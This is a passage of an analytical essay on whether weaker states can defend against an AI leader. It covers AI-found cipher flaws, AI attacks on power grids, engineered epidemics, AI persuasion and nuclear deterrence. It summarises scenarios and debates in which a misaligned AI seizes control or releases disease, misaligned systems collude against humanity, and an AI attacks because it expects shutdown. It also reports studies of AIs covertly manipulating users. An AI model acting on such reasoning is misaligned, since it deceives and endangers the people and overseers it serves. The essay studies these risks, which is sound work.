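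The next discoveries did affect some of the cryptography now used online. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had found flaws in it while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies did not name the ciphers or publish their methods. They told the US government first, and wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also concludes from the statement that cryptography in general is not about to collapse.

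The remedy is to replace the ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Cryptographers designed those standards to withstand quantum computers and based them on different mathematics. On December 2 the US government had urged organisations to adopt them as soon as possible, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, but most power companies and ministries will be slower than these two leading software developers.

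The order in which countries learned of the weaknesses matters more to a follower than the technical details. Two American companies knew first, followed by the American government. Other countries found out because the companies and the government chose to tell them. A leader that wanted to dominate the others could have kept the discovery secret and read their messages, and they would have had no way to notice.

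Switching ciphers also can't protect data an attacker has already copied. Repairing a software flaw protects a machine from then on, but a leader that recorded a follower's traffic in 2020 can read it once it learns to break the cipher. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this risk as an inequality. If a secret has to last x years, changing ciphers takes y years and the present cipher will be broken in z years, the secret is in danger whenever x + y > z. A government that needs 10 years of secrecy and 3 years to change ciphers needs its present cipher to last 13 years.

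The new standards might fail as well. HAWK, a post-quantum design, failed when an AI model examined it closely. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is fairly hopeful because AI has become good at breaking ciphers just as the world is choosing new ones, so in the best case the ciphers that survive will deserve more trust. But surviving gives less assurance against a leader whose unreleased models may be much better than those used for the testing. Followers can encrypt important data twice, with ciphers from different mathematical families, so that an attacker has to break both. If each cipher had an independent 10 percent chance of being broken within a decade, the chance of both being broken would be 1 percent, though one advance in mathematics could break both at once.

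Green also mentions a worse case, which theorists call Minicrypt, where ciphers with shared keys still work but strangers have no way to agree on a key over an open line. Governments could still talk to their embassies and armed forces, since they can deliver keys by courier, but much of online commerce would have to change. If AI broke the shared-key ciphers too, the one-time pad would still work. Encryption therefore has a threshold for a few vital links, as long as the machines at each end are secure. For everything else, security depends on unproved assumptions, which a leader may be the first to disprove.

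### Keeping the power on

A power grid can suffer a break-in and still do its job. For infrastructure, the aim is to keep essential services running, or to restore them before the damage becomes unbearable, rather than to keep every intruder out. Ukraine has had to do this several times since 2015:

| Attack | People affected | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
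| December 2016, a substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's electricity use | A little over an hour |
| April 2022, high-voltage substations | None, but up to two million people at risk | Defenders stopped the attack |

The 2015 attack was the first known cyberattack to cut off the public's electricity. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway analysed it in 2016 for the American power industry's information-sharing centre. They found that the attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months before the outage. The companies lost control of their substations, so they sent crews to close the switches by hand, and power was back within six hours. The attackers had also damaged some of the remote-control equipment, and the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months afterwards.

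AI would shorten the preparation. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the American consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar control systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. One model started from a compromised machine at the network's edge and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in alarming results, and a laboratory has fewer complications than a national grid. Still, a leader could run many such attacks at once, while the attackers in 2015 reached only three companies.

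Frequent attacks could wear down a country even if it recovers quickly from each one. If an attacker cuts the power once a week and crews need six hours to restore it, customers are without electricity 3.6 percent of the time. Daily attacks would raise that to 25 percent. Crews can stop these outages by leaving the remote controls disconnected and working the switches by hand, because no AI can hack a hand-operated switch over a network. Manual operation therefore limits this kind of damage however capable the attacker becomes, but it requires trained staff at many sites, and companies tend to cut those staff when automation works well.

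Separating the control network from the internet is a weaker protection. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was separated this way, but the Stuxnet malware still got in and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010. Data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction, block attacks over the network more reliably. A company can use them to monitor a plant from outside without letting any commands in. But someone still has to bring in new equipment and updates, and an attacker can try to compromise those before they arrive.

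The worst attacks would destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands. Suppose a country has 200 large transformers and 10 spares, and can buy 20 more a year. If an attack destroys eight, the country can replace them all from stock, but if it destroys 50, the country is 40 short and needs two years to recover. Spares therefore allow quick recovery from a small attack but not from one on the whole grid.

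Engineers can also make the equipment harder to destroy. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the control computer sends, and an independent protective relay with no network connection can disconnect a machine before it tears itself apart. A country with 200 transformers can fit every one with such protection. This comes close to the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, because the number of transformers is finite. The protection works only against the kinds of damage that engineers foresaw, and a leader's AI might find others.

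None of these devices stops missiles or drones, which did far more harm to Ukraine's grid after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 than any cyberattack had. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2022 and 2023 Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity. Ukraine bought and borrowed equipment from abroad, imported electricity and rationed what it had, and it continued to govern itself and fight. But it had a great deal of foreign help, which a country facing the AI leader might not get if its potential helpers were also under attack.

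Weaker states may not have long to prepare. In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In *Cyber chief*, the head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Companies can practise operating manually in that time, but a large power transformer can take two to four years to arrive.

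## Defence against engineered epidemics and AI persuasion

Practice at running its grid by hand won't help a power company if most of its crews fall ill, or if its directors come to believe that nobody would attack it. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) deals with both dangers, and makes the fullest case so far that defenders slightly weaker than the leader can hold out.

Buterin was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In it, the United States and China race to build superhuman AI that turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers never intended. In the worse of the two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of both countries' robots and factories. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

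In this scenario, the attacker is an AI acting for itself rather than a state. A government that hoped to rule other countries would gain little from a disease that killed the people there and might also kill its own. An AI that no longer needed people would have neither of these reasons to avoid releasing one.

Buterin mainly objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same. Medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later people are no better protected against a virus than they are today. Buterin thinks if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

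### When an outbreak dies out

Epidemics have a true threshold, which is a reproduction number, R, of one. R is the average number of people whom each case infects. If 100 people have a disease and R is 0.8, they infect 80 others, who infect 64, and the outbreak ends after about 500 cases in all. If R is 1.2, the twentieth round of infection alone adds more than 3,800 cases. A country that keeps R below one at home is protected even if its neighbours do nothing, because outbreaks that arrive from abroad die out.

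A stronger attacker can still do more damage by infecting more people directly. With R at 0.8, each person infected at the start leads to five cases in total, so a release that infects a thousand people causes about 5,000 cases. But the disease can't spread to the whole population by itself, which Consensus-1 requires.

Buterin suggests three measures that would lower R. By his rough estimates, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected would cut it by 3, and strengthening the immune system would cut it by 1.5. If the three effects multiply, then

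R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18

where R₀ is the reproduction number when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Buterin concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

Measles is the usual benchmark because it is among the most contagious diseases known. Epidemiologists have long put its R₀ at 12 to 18, so Buterin's measures would bring R to between 0.67 and 1, which leaves no margin at the top of the range. That range is also doubtful. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* used 172 surveys from 57 countries and got values from 0.93 to 147, and fewer than 13 percent of the surveys gave values between 12 and 18. Two models of the 2025 outbreak in Texas and New Mexico gave about 30 and 75, according to *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak*. The highest figures are uncertain because they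 depend heavily on how many people the modellers assume were already immune. In the first of the two models, R₀ is about 20 if 92 percent were immune and 83 if 98 percent were.

Coverage matters as much as the disease. Suppose that air cleaning reaches only the places where 70 percent of transmission happens. Its factor then falls from 4 to about 2.1, and the combined factor from 18 to about 9.5:

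| R₀ | R with all measures everywhere | R with air cleaning for 70 percent of transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

A disease with an R₀ of 3, roughly that of the first strain of COVID-19, would die out even with the gaps, but measles would not.

### Do the measures work?

Buterin gives no sources for his three factors, but there is some evidence for the first. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues compared classrooms near Philadelphia with and without ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. About 13 percent of the susceptible children in rooms with lamps caught measles, compared with about 54 percent in rooms without them, a fourfold difference. In 2022 Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues reported a similar result for COVID-19 in Italian schools, where the risk of infection was at least 74 percent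 lower with mechanical ventilation. That study was not a randomised trial, so the ventilated schools may have been safer for other reasons.

Later trials of ultraviolet lamps in schools in rural New York and near London found much less benefit, apparently because the children infected one another in places without lamps, such as school buses. A fourfold reduction seems achievable inside a treated room, but a government would have to treat most shared indoor spaces to get the same reduction across the whole country.

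The factor of 3 requires that people are warned when they have caused only a third of the infections they otherwise would, and that everyone then isolates. If a test warns them after half of those infections, the factor is at most 2. Isolation helped to end the SARS epidemic of 2003 after about 8,000 cases, because people with SARS mostly infected others once they were visibly ill. It worked less well against COVID-19, which people often passed on before they had symptoms. The factor of 1.5 is the most speculative, since it relies on treatments that don't yet exist in the form Buterin has in mind.

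Early detection gives a government time to act, though it doesn't lower R by itself. If each case infects three others every five days, a government that finds the outbreak 30 days earlier faces about 1/700 as many new cases. In 2013 Israel found wild poliovirus in its sewage and vaccinated children before the virus paralysed anyone. Those tests looked for a known virus. A new one is harder to find, and Buterin proposes sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything unfamiliar.

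### Beyond measles

An AI might design a disease that spreads more easily than measles. If its R₀ were 40, Buterin's measures would leave R at 2.2, and the disease would still spread. R₀ must have some ceiling, because a person can infect only the people they meet or share air with, but nobody knows how close to it a designed disease could come. A follower can add a margin of safety by cleaning the air more thoroughly and stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers. Filters trap particles whatever pathogen the particles carry, so a designed virus is not much harder to filter than an ordinary one.

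Filters and ultraviolet lamps also exist already, so a follower can install them without waiting for its AI to catch up. The lag is therefore zero, and only the deployment time counts. If fitting out a country's buildings takes five years and the leader's AI can design such a disease in three, the country is exposed for two years. Starting two years earlier would prevent this.

The threshold doesn't exist for agents that don't spread from person to person, such as poisons, or anthrax, which people rarely catch from one another. Clean air reduces the dose of an inhaled agent, but an attacker with more of it can harm more people. Buterin also excludes mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He thinks neither could bring the sudden, complete victory in the scenario,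 and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. He doesn't work out either case, so the figure of 18 doesn't cover them.

### Persuasion without a threshold

All these measures need public support. Viliam, a commenter on LessWrong, guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would prepare, and suggested that an AI could keep the number low by making preparation look foolish. Buterin takes this danger seriously, but he doesn't say what level of defence against persuasion would be enough. He wants people to get their information from a wider range of sources and to have a personal AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". This is the relative view, because the personal AI has to keep improving as the persuader does.

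AI is already better than people at persuasion in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, mostly about British political issues. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, talking to an AI made participants more likely to sign real petitions.

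Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from writing more and writing faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The advantage may therefore have a ceiling, since people can read only so much, but a cleverer AI might also choose better arguments. Researchers disagree about which arguments work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that appeals to take action were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not.

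Persuading people who haven't agreed to a debate is much harder. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans an AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert method would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open one 21 percent.

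The quiet method failed mainly because it had too few opportunities to influence people. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics, 40 percent of the people targeted never saw a mention of basic income. An AI trying to win over a whole population would face the same problem, but one advising a defence minister would not, because the minister would ask it about defence every day. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, expects the leading AI to get its way largely by lobbying and steering the people in charge. Buterin also thinks these people matter most, and that it would be enough at first to give good defensive AI to politicians, civil servants and key company staff, which is far easier than equipping everyone.

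### Can a weaker assistant protect people?

In the first experiments, a weaker AI helped people resist manipulation by a stronger one. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with the help of an AI. When the AI had a hidden goal, people made the decision that served that goal 65.4 percent of the time. That fell to 30.4 percent when a second AI, the warden, read the conversation and privately warned them. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator.

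Wachowiak and colleagues then varied the warden's ability in simulations that used other AI models in place of the people. The manipulator succeeded in 34.7 percent of cases with no warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as itself, so even a weak warden provided most of the protection. This is encouraging for followers, but simulated people are a poor guide to real ones, and the manipulator could not see the warnings. A leader could train its AI against followers' wardens until it got past them, much as Bono expects attackers to adapt to cybersecurity defences.

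Wardens also raise false alarms. In the human study, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the AI they were talking to was honest. If a minister's warden kept objecting to good advice, the minister might switch it off.

Warnings may work even when people don't recognise the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that tried to steer them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut the share of the AI's recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent, although 80 percent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. Briefing people about the tricks in advance had no significant effect, and neither did making them write a response to each warning. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have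 missed smaller benefits.

A person could also listen to two AI models arguing opposite sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with little-known scientific topics. Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the correct answer from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI adviser didn't help. But the two debaters were copies of the same model, so the result may not hold when the defender's model is slightly weaker than the attacker's. AI models acting as judges gained little or nothing in most tests, and one apparently did worse after the debate, so a follower can't simply leave the judging to a weaker AI.

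### Where the defensive AI comes from

Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control have to run the world's physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack and disable everyone's defences at once, which depends on how far defenders can secure their software. And it must not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

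Kokotajlo mainly objects that nobody in the scenario has a trustworthy AI to defend them. Humanity "never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone", and by 2028 the leading companies have bought, absorbed or crushed their rivals. Cures for cancer and ageing don't contradict this, because the same few AI systems develop all the new technology. Replying to Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argued that if all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, the defensive tools come from that coalition too, and it can choose not to make the tools that would stop it, or make them badly.

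Tom Davidson doubted that an AI could do this unnoticed. Human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and compare it with the AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, they would have reason to suspect it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo answered that the AI would fund many impressive defensive projects but not the few that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether the gaps were deliberate.

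Davidson's check works better for some defences than for others. Anyone with a particle counter can measure whether a filter cleans the air, so a country can use a filter designed by an AI it distrusts once it has tested it. Advice is much harder to check. An assistant that warns a minister about 99 manipulative messages but not about the hundredth looks almost perfect. Using several assistants helps only if they don't share a flaw. Demski thinks shared flaws are likely, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

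Lukas Finnveden expects that separate misaligned systems could also agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that any one of them could inform on the others, and that people can offer it a legally binding reward for doing so, whereas an AI plotting to seize power asks its partners to trust a lawbreaker. Finnveden agreed that such offers were worth making but doubted that people would offer enough.

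These objections are strongest when the threat is an AI acting for itself. A follower that fears a leading state can get its AI assistants from that state's rivals, which have good reason to expose its manipulation, and would be making a mistake if it bought them from the leader.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind the defenders can be. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, because the leader's AI would think of something the defenders' AI had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thinks making AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month gap is fine, because an attacker needs years to build factories and robots. That delay may apply to attacks that use robots, but it doesn't apply to persuasion, because an AI can win people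 over by conversation without building factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Prototype wardens have appeared since then, which partly answers his question. But a prototype tested on 120 people doesn't refute his larger point that people rarely build defences before they need them.

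### An attack that might partly fail

Buterin claims that a high probability of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position from launching a biological attack. He doesn't claim that humanity would come through such an attack unharmed. Suppose the AI values complete victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and expects w if it carries on peacefully. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is greater than w, so defences that raise its chance of failing deter it less well when w is low. An AI that expects 0.9 from waiting won't attack if it has a 20 percent chance of failing. But one that expects people to shut it down soon, and so puts w at 0.1, will attack even if it has an 80 percent chance of failing.

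*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's own group, AI Futures, gives this reasoning a central role. Three American companies are within a month of one another, and one of them builds a trustworthy AI. Two misaligned systems join forces, as Finnveden feared, but put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so they negotiate. They leave Earth to humanity and its AI, and take three quarters of the rest of the universe. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real AI, but AI Futures evidently finds it plausible that AIs that doubt an attack would succeed would bargain instead, and that the threat of attack would get them very good terms.

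Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could stop any particular method of attack, including a biological one, and that reality would probably be messier than his scenario. He also agrees with Buterin that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. But he distinguishes between preventing a sudden, total victory and preventing the leader from winning a war. He writes that even if France's power grid and computers could withstand a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

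## Nuclear retaliation as a threshold

France might not have to beat that army, because it could threaten nuclear strikes on the cities of whichever country sent the robots. The threat is believable only if some of France's nuclear weapons would survive an attack meant to destroy them all. A country whose weapons would survive has a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

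Nuclear retaliation is the main historical case of a fixed threshold in defence. Once enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, it matters little how many more its rival has. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Goldstein and Salib conclude that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world".

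### How many weapons are enough

On their best day in August 1944, British defences shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached England. London kept functioning after the other four hit it, but four atomic bombs would have devastated the city. A defence that stops 96 percent of an attack is therefore excellent against ordinary bombs but nearly useless against nuclear ones.

In *Implications for Military Policy*, a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that an attacker that suffered nuclear retaliation would lose more, even if it won, than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth the losses. It would therefore make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other. Elsewhere in the book, Brodie writes that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had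 2,000 and the other 6,000. A good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, is enough to deter an attack.

A Hoover Institution critique of the book objects that the number of bombs stops mattering only if neither side can destroy the other's bombs or defend itself against them. The objection is sound. The side with 6,000 bombs could aim two at each of its rival's 2,000 and still have 2,000 left. If each bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, only about 20 of the rival's would survive. American governments evidently agreed. According to a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the United States never fully accepted that it had to remain vulnerable, and spent extraordinary sums over decades trying to end that vulnerability.

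How many weapons survive depends on how reliably the attacker can destroy each one. If a country has n weapons and the attacker destroys each independently with probability p, then

average number of survivors = n(1 − p), and chance of destroying them all = pⁿ

For a country with 200 weapons:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|
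| 0.90 | 20 | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.95 | 10 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker that can destroy 95 percent of an arsenal has almost no chance of destroying all of it. But the last two rows show that the threshold can move. If the attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each weapon, a follower could cut the chance of losing its whole arsenal from 13 percent to about 2 percent by doubling it to 400 weapons. If the attacker then improved to 0.999, the follower would need about 2,000 weapons to get back to 13 percent. The number of weapons a follower needs is inversely proportional to the attacker's failure rate, so nuclear deterrence has a fixed threshold only if something stops that rate from falling towards zero.

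An attacker may also settle for less than complete success. At 0.99, it has a 68 percent chance of facing no more than two surviving weapons. Sam Winter-Levy explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that strategists disagree about whether partial success is worth attempting. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But the American government has long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An AI acting for itself might not mind losing cities, as long as it kept the computers and factories it needed.

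### Finding and destroying every weapon

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was already reducing attackers' failure rates. They summarise their article in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding and moving them, and having many weapons of several kinds. Lieber and Press think more accurate missiles have made silos less protective, better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons.

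Their clearest evidence concerns silos. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, the chance was about 90 percent. If each warhead hits or misses independently, an attacker that wanted a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 silos would have needed 49 warheads per silo in 1985, or 9,800 in total. In 2017, it would have needed two per silo, or 400. The protection from concrete depended on missiles being inaccurate. A silo's owner can still launch its missile before the attack arrives, but it would have to decide within minutes, relying on sensors that have given false alarms before.

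A country's best protection is therefore to hide its weapons. Lieber and Press think this is getting harder too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data faster. At times during the Cold War, it trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea. Lieber and Press still expect the strongest countries to be able to deploy forces that would survive an attack, but they expect weaker countries, with small arsenals, to struggle.

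Winter-Levy accepts that AI could reduce by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. He is much more doubtful about submarines. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided without detecting each other. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

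The hiding side can also respond, and most of its options are cheap and simple. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster, and move them at night or under cloud. Submarines can play recordings of other submarines to mislead listeners, and Russian and Chinese submarines can stay near home, where their own navies protect them. A follower could adopt many of these measures without any AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of these measures don't require technology as advanced as the attacker's.

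Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 900 dummies, and the attacker has enough warheads for 200 vehicles. If the attacker can't tell them apart, it will hit about 20 real launchers, and 80 will survive. If its AI classifies 90 percent of the vehicles correctly, it will pick out 90 real launchers and 90 dummies and can hit them all, leaving about ten real launchers. The dummies protect far fewer launchers as the attacker's AI improves, but enough weapons still survive to destroy ten cities.

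The strongest counterargument is that much of an arsenal isn't hidden in peacetime. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that most nuclear powers have only a fraction of their submarines at sea. An attacker who struck without warning would know the position of every weapon except those on a handful of submarines.

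So n should count the separate targets an attacker has to find, not the warheads on them. If a country's 200 warheads are on 200 scattered trucks, an attacker that destroys each truck with probability 0.95 has a 1 in 29,000 chance of destroying them all. If they are on four submarines, and it destroys each submarine with the same probability, the chance is 81 percent. Britain has nuclear weapons only on submarines, so it is especially vulnerable to advances in finding them. A follower can respond by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing its launchers in peacetime. This doesn't require better AI, but it takes more crews and money and raises the risk of accidents.

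### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An AI leader might instead leave the weapons alone and block the order to use them. The networks that detect an attack, inform a country's leaders and carry their orders are large and complicated. The American one has more than 150 separate systems.

This kind of attack breaks the assumption that each weapon survives or fails independently. If every launcher waits for an order from the same network, one failure disables them all. Let c be the chance that the attacker brings the network down for long enough. The chance of no retaliation is then

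c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c is 10 percent, p is 0.95 and n is 200, the chance is 10 percent instead of 1 in 29,000. Building more weapons would not help, because the chance never falls below c, however large n is.

Shared failures matter in the search for weapons too. Suppose an attacker's tracking system finds all 200 weapons 99 percent of the time and none of them the other 1 percent. On average two weapons escape, the same as for an attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. But the first attacker destroys the whole arsenal 99 percent of the time, instead of 13 percent. A breakthrough in sensing that works on every submarine of a given type would create this risk. A follower is better off with several types of weapon that would not all fail for the same reason.

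Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Even an attack that only delayed retaliation could give the attacker time to destroy more weapons. Cyber defence is the part of nuclear defence where a follower most needs AI nearly as capable as the leader's, since the leader's AI may find flaws that the follower's can't. Governments can limit the danger by using several networks with different software, and older equipment with no software. As with encrypting data twice, this works only if no single flaw disables them all.

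Other safeguards do not involve AI. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may tell the captain to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. An attacker that brought down every network could still face retaliation under orders given in advance.

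But these safeguards make an accidental war more likely. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers launch, or let machines make more of the decision. Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident nuclear powers are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that allow a conflict to escalate at machine speed. Nuclear powers endorse keeping a human "in the loop", but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that they have no agreed definition of this and no way to enforce it.

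### Stopping the missiles in flight

Missile defence would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose the strike destroys each of 200 weapons with probability 0.95, and missile defence intercepts each survivor with probability 0.9. On average, one weapon reaches its target, compared with ten without missile defence. The chance that none gets through rises from 1 in 29,000 to 37 percent. For this reason, Pimpale calls missile defence the part that makes the whole plan viable.

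Present missile defences are nowhere near good enough. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all of the first eleven, and would then have no interceptors left. Winter-Levy mentions American plans for a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

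AI could predict a missile's path better, distinguish warheads from dummies and help design lighter interceptors, but the retaliating side still has the easier job. A defender can eventually repair every flaw on a list, but there is no similar point at which it has enough interceptors, because the retaliating side can add dummy warheads, which usually cost much less than the interceptors they waste. A follower can build dummies without good AI, and can vary what they look like in its missile tests so that the leader's AI learns from misleading data. It can also use weapons that avoid the interceptors. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and interceptors built to hit missiles in space can't stop it.

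Defence is also harder because each launcher can carry many warheads. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200. If a single submarine escaped with a full load, a defence that stopped 90 percent of its warheads would let 20 through.

### If the leader's weapons become cheap

So far the follower's advantage has mostly been cost, since hiding is cheaper than searching and a missile is cheaper than the interceptor that stops it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a lead in AI could reverse this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor for it costs $10 million, the follower can add missiles for less than the leader spends to stop them. But if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, each missile the follower adds costs ten times what the leader spends to stop it.

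Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is office work, which makes the idea more plausible. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale's example is a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Most of the difference is the cost of designing and testing something that companies make in small numbers. Pimpale therefore expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A leader could then afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and around 100,000 in space, along with enough satellites to watch for submarines and launchers everywhere.

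However, a tenfold fall would not reverse the ratio in Pimpale's example, because it would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall. Judging by the company accounts, even a tenfold fall would be difficult. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the two companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they spend now. To get down to 10 percent, they would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent.

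Pimpale also assumes that the follower's costs stay fixed, but the follower gets better AI too, after a lag. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to build its new forces once its lead was large enough. Long before then, a follower six months behind would have AI as good as the leader had when it started building. The leader's AI would have improved again by that time, but costs can't fall below the price of the materials. Once the leader pays little more than that for a satellite or a missile, better AI saves it almost nothing, and a follower can later reach nearly the same price.

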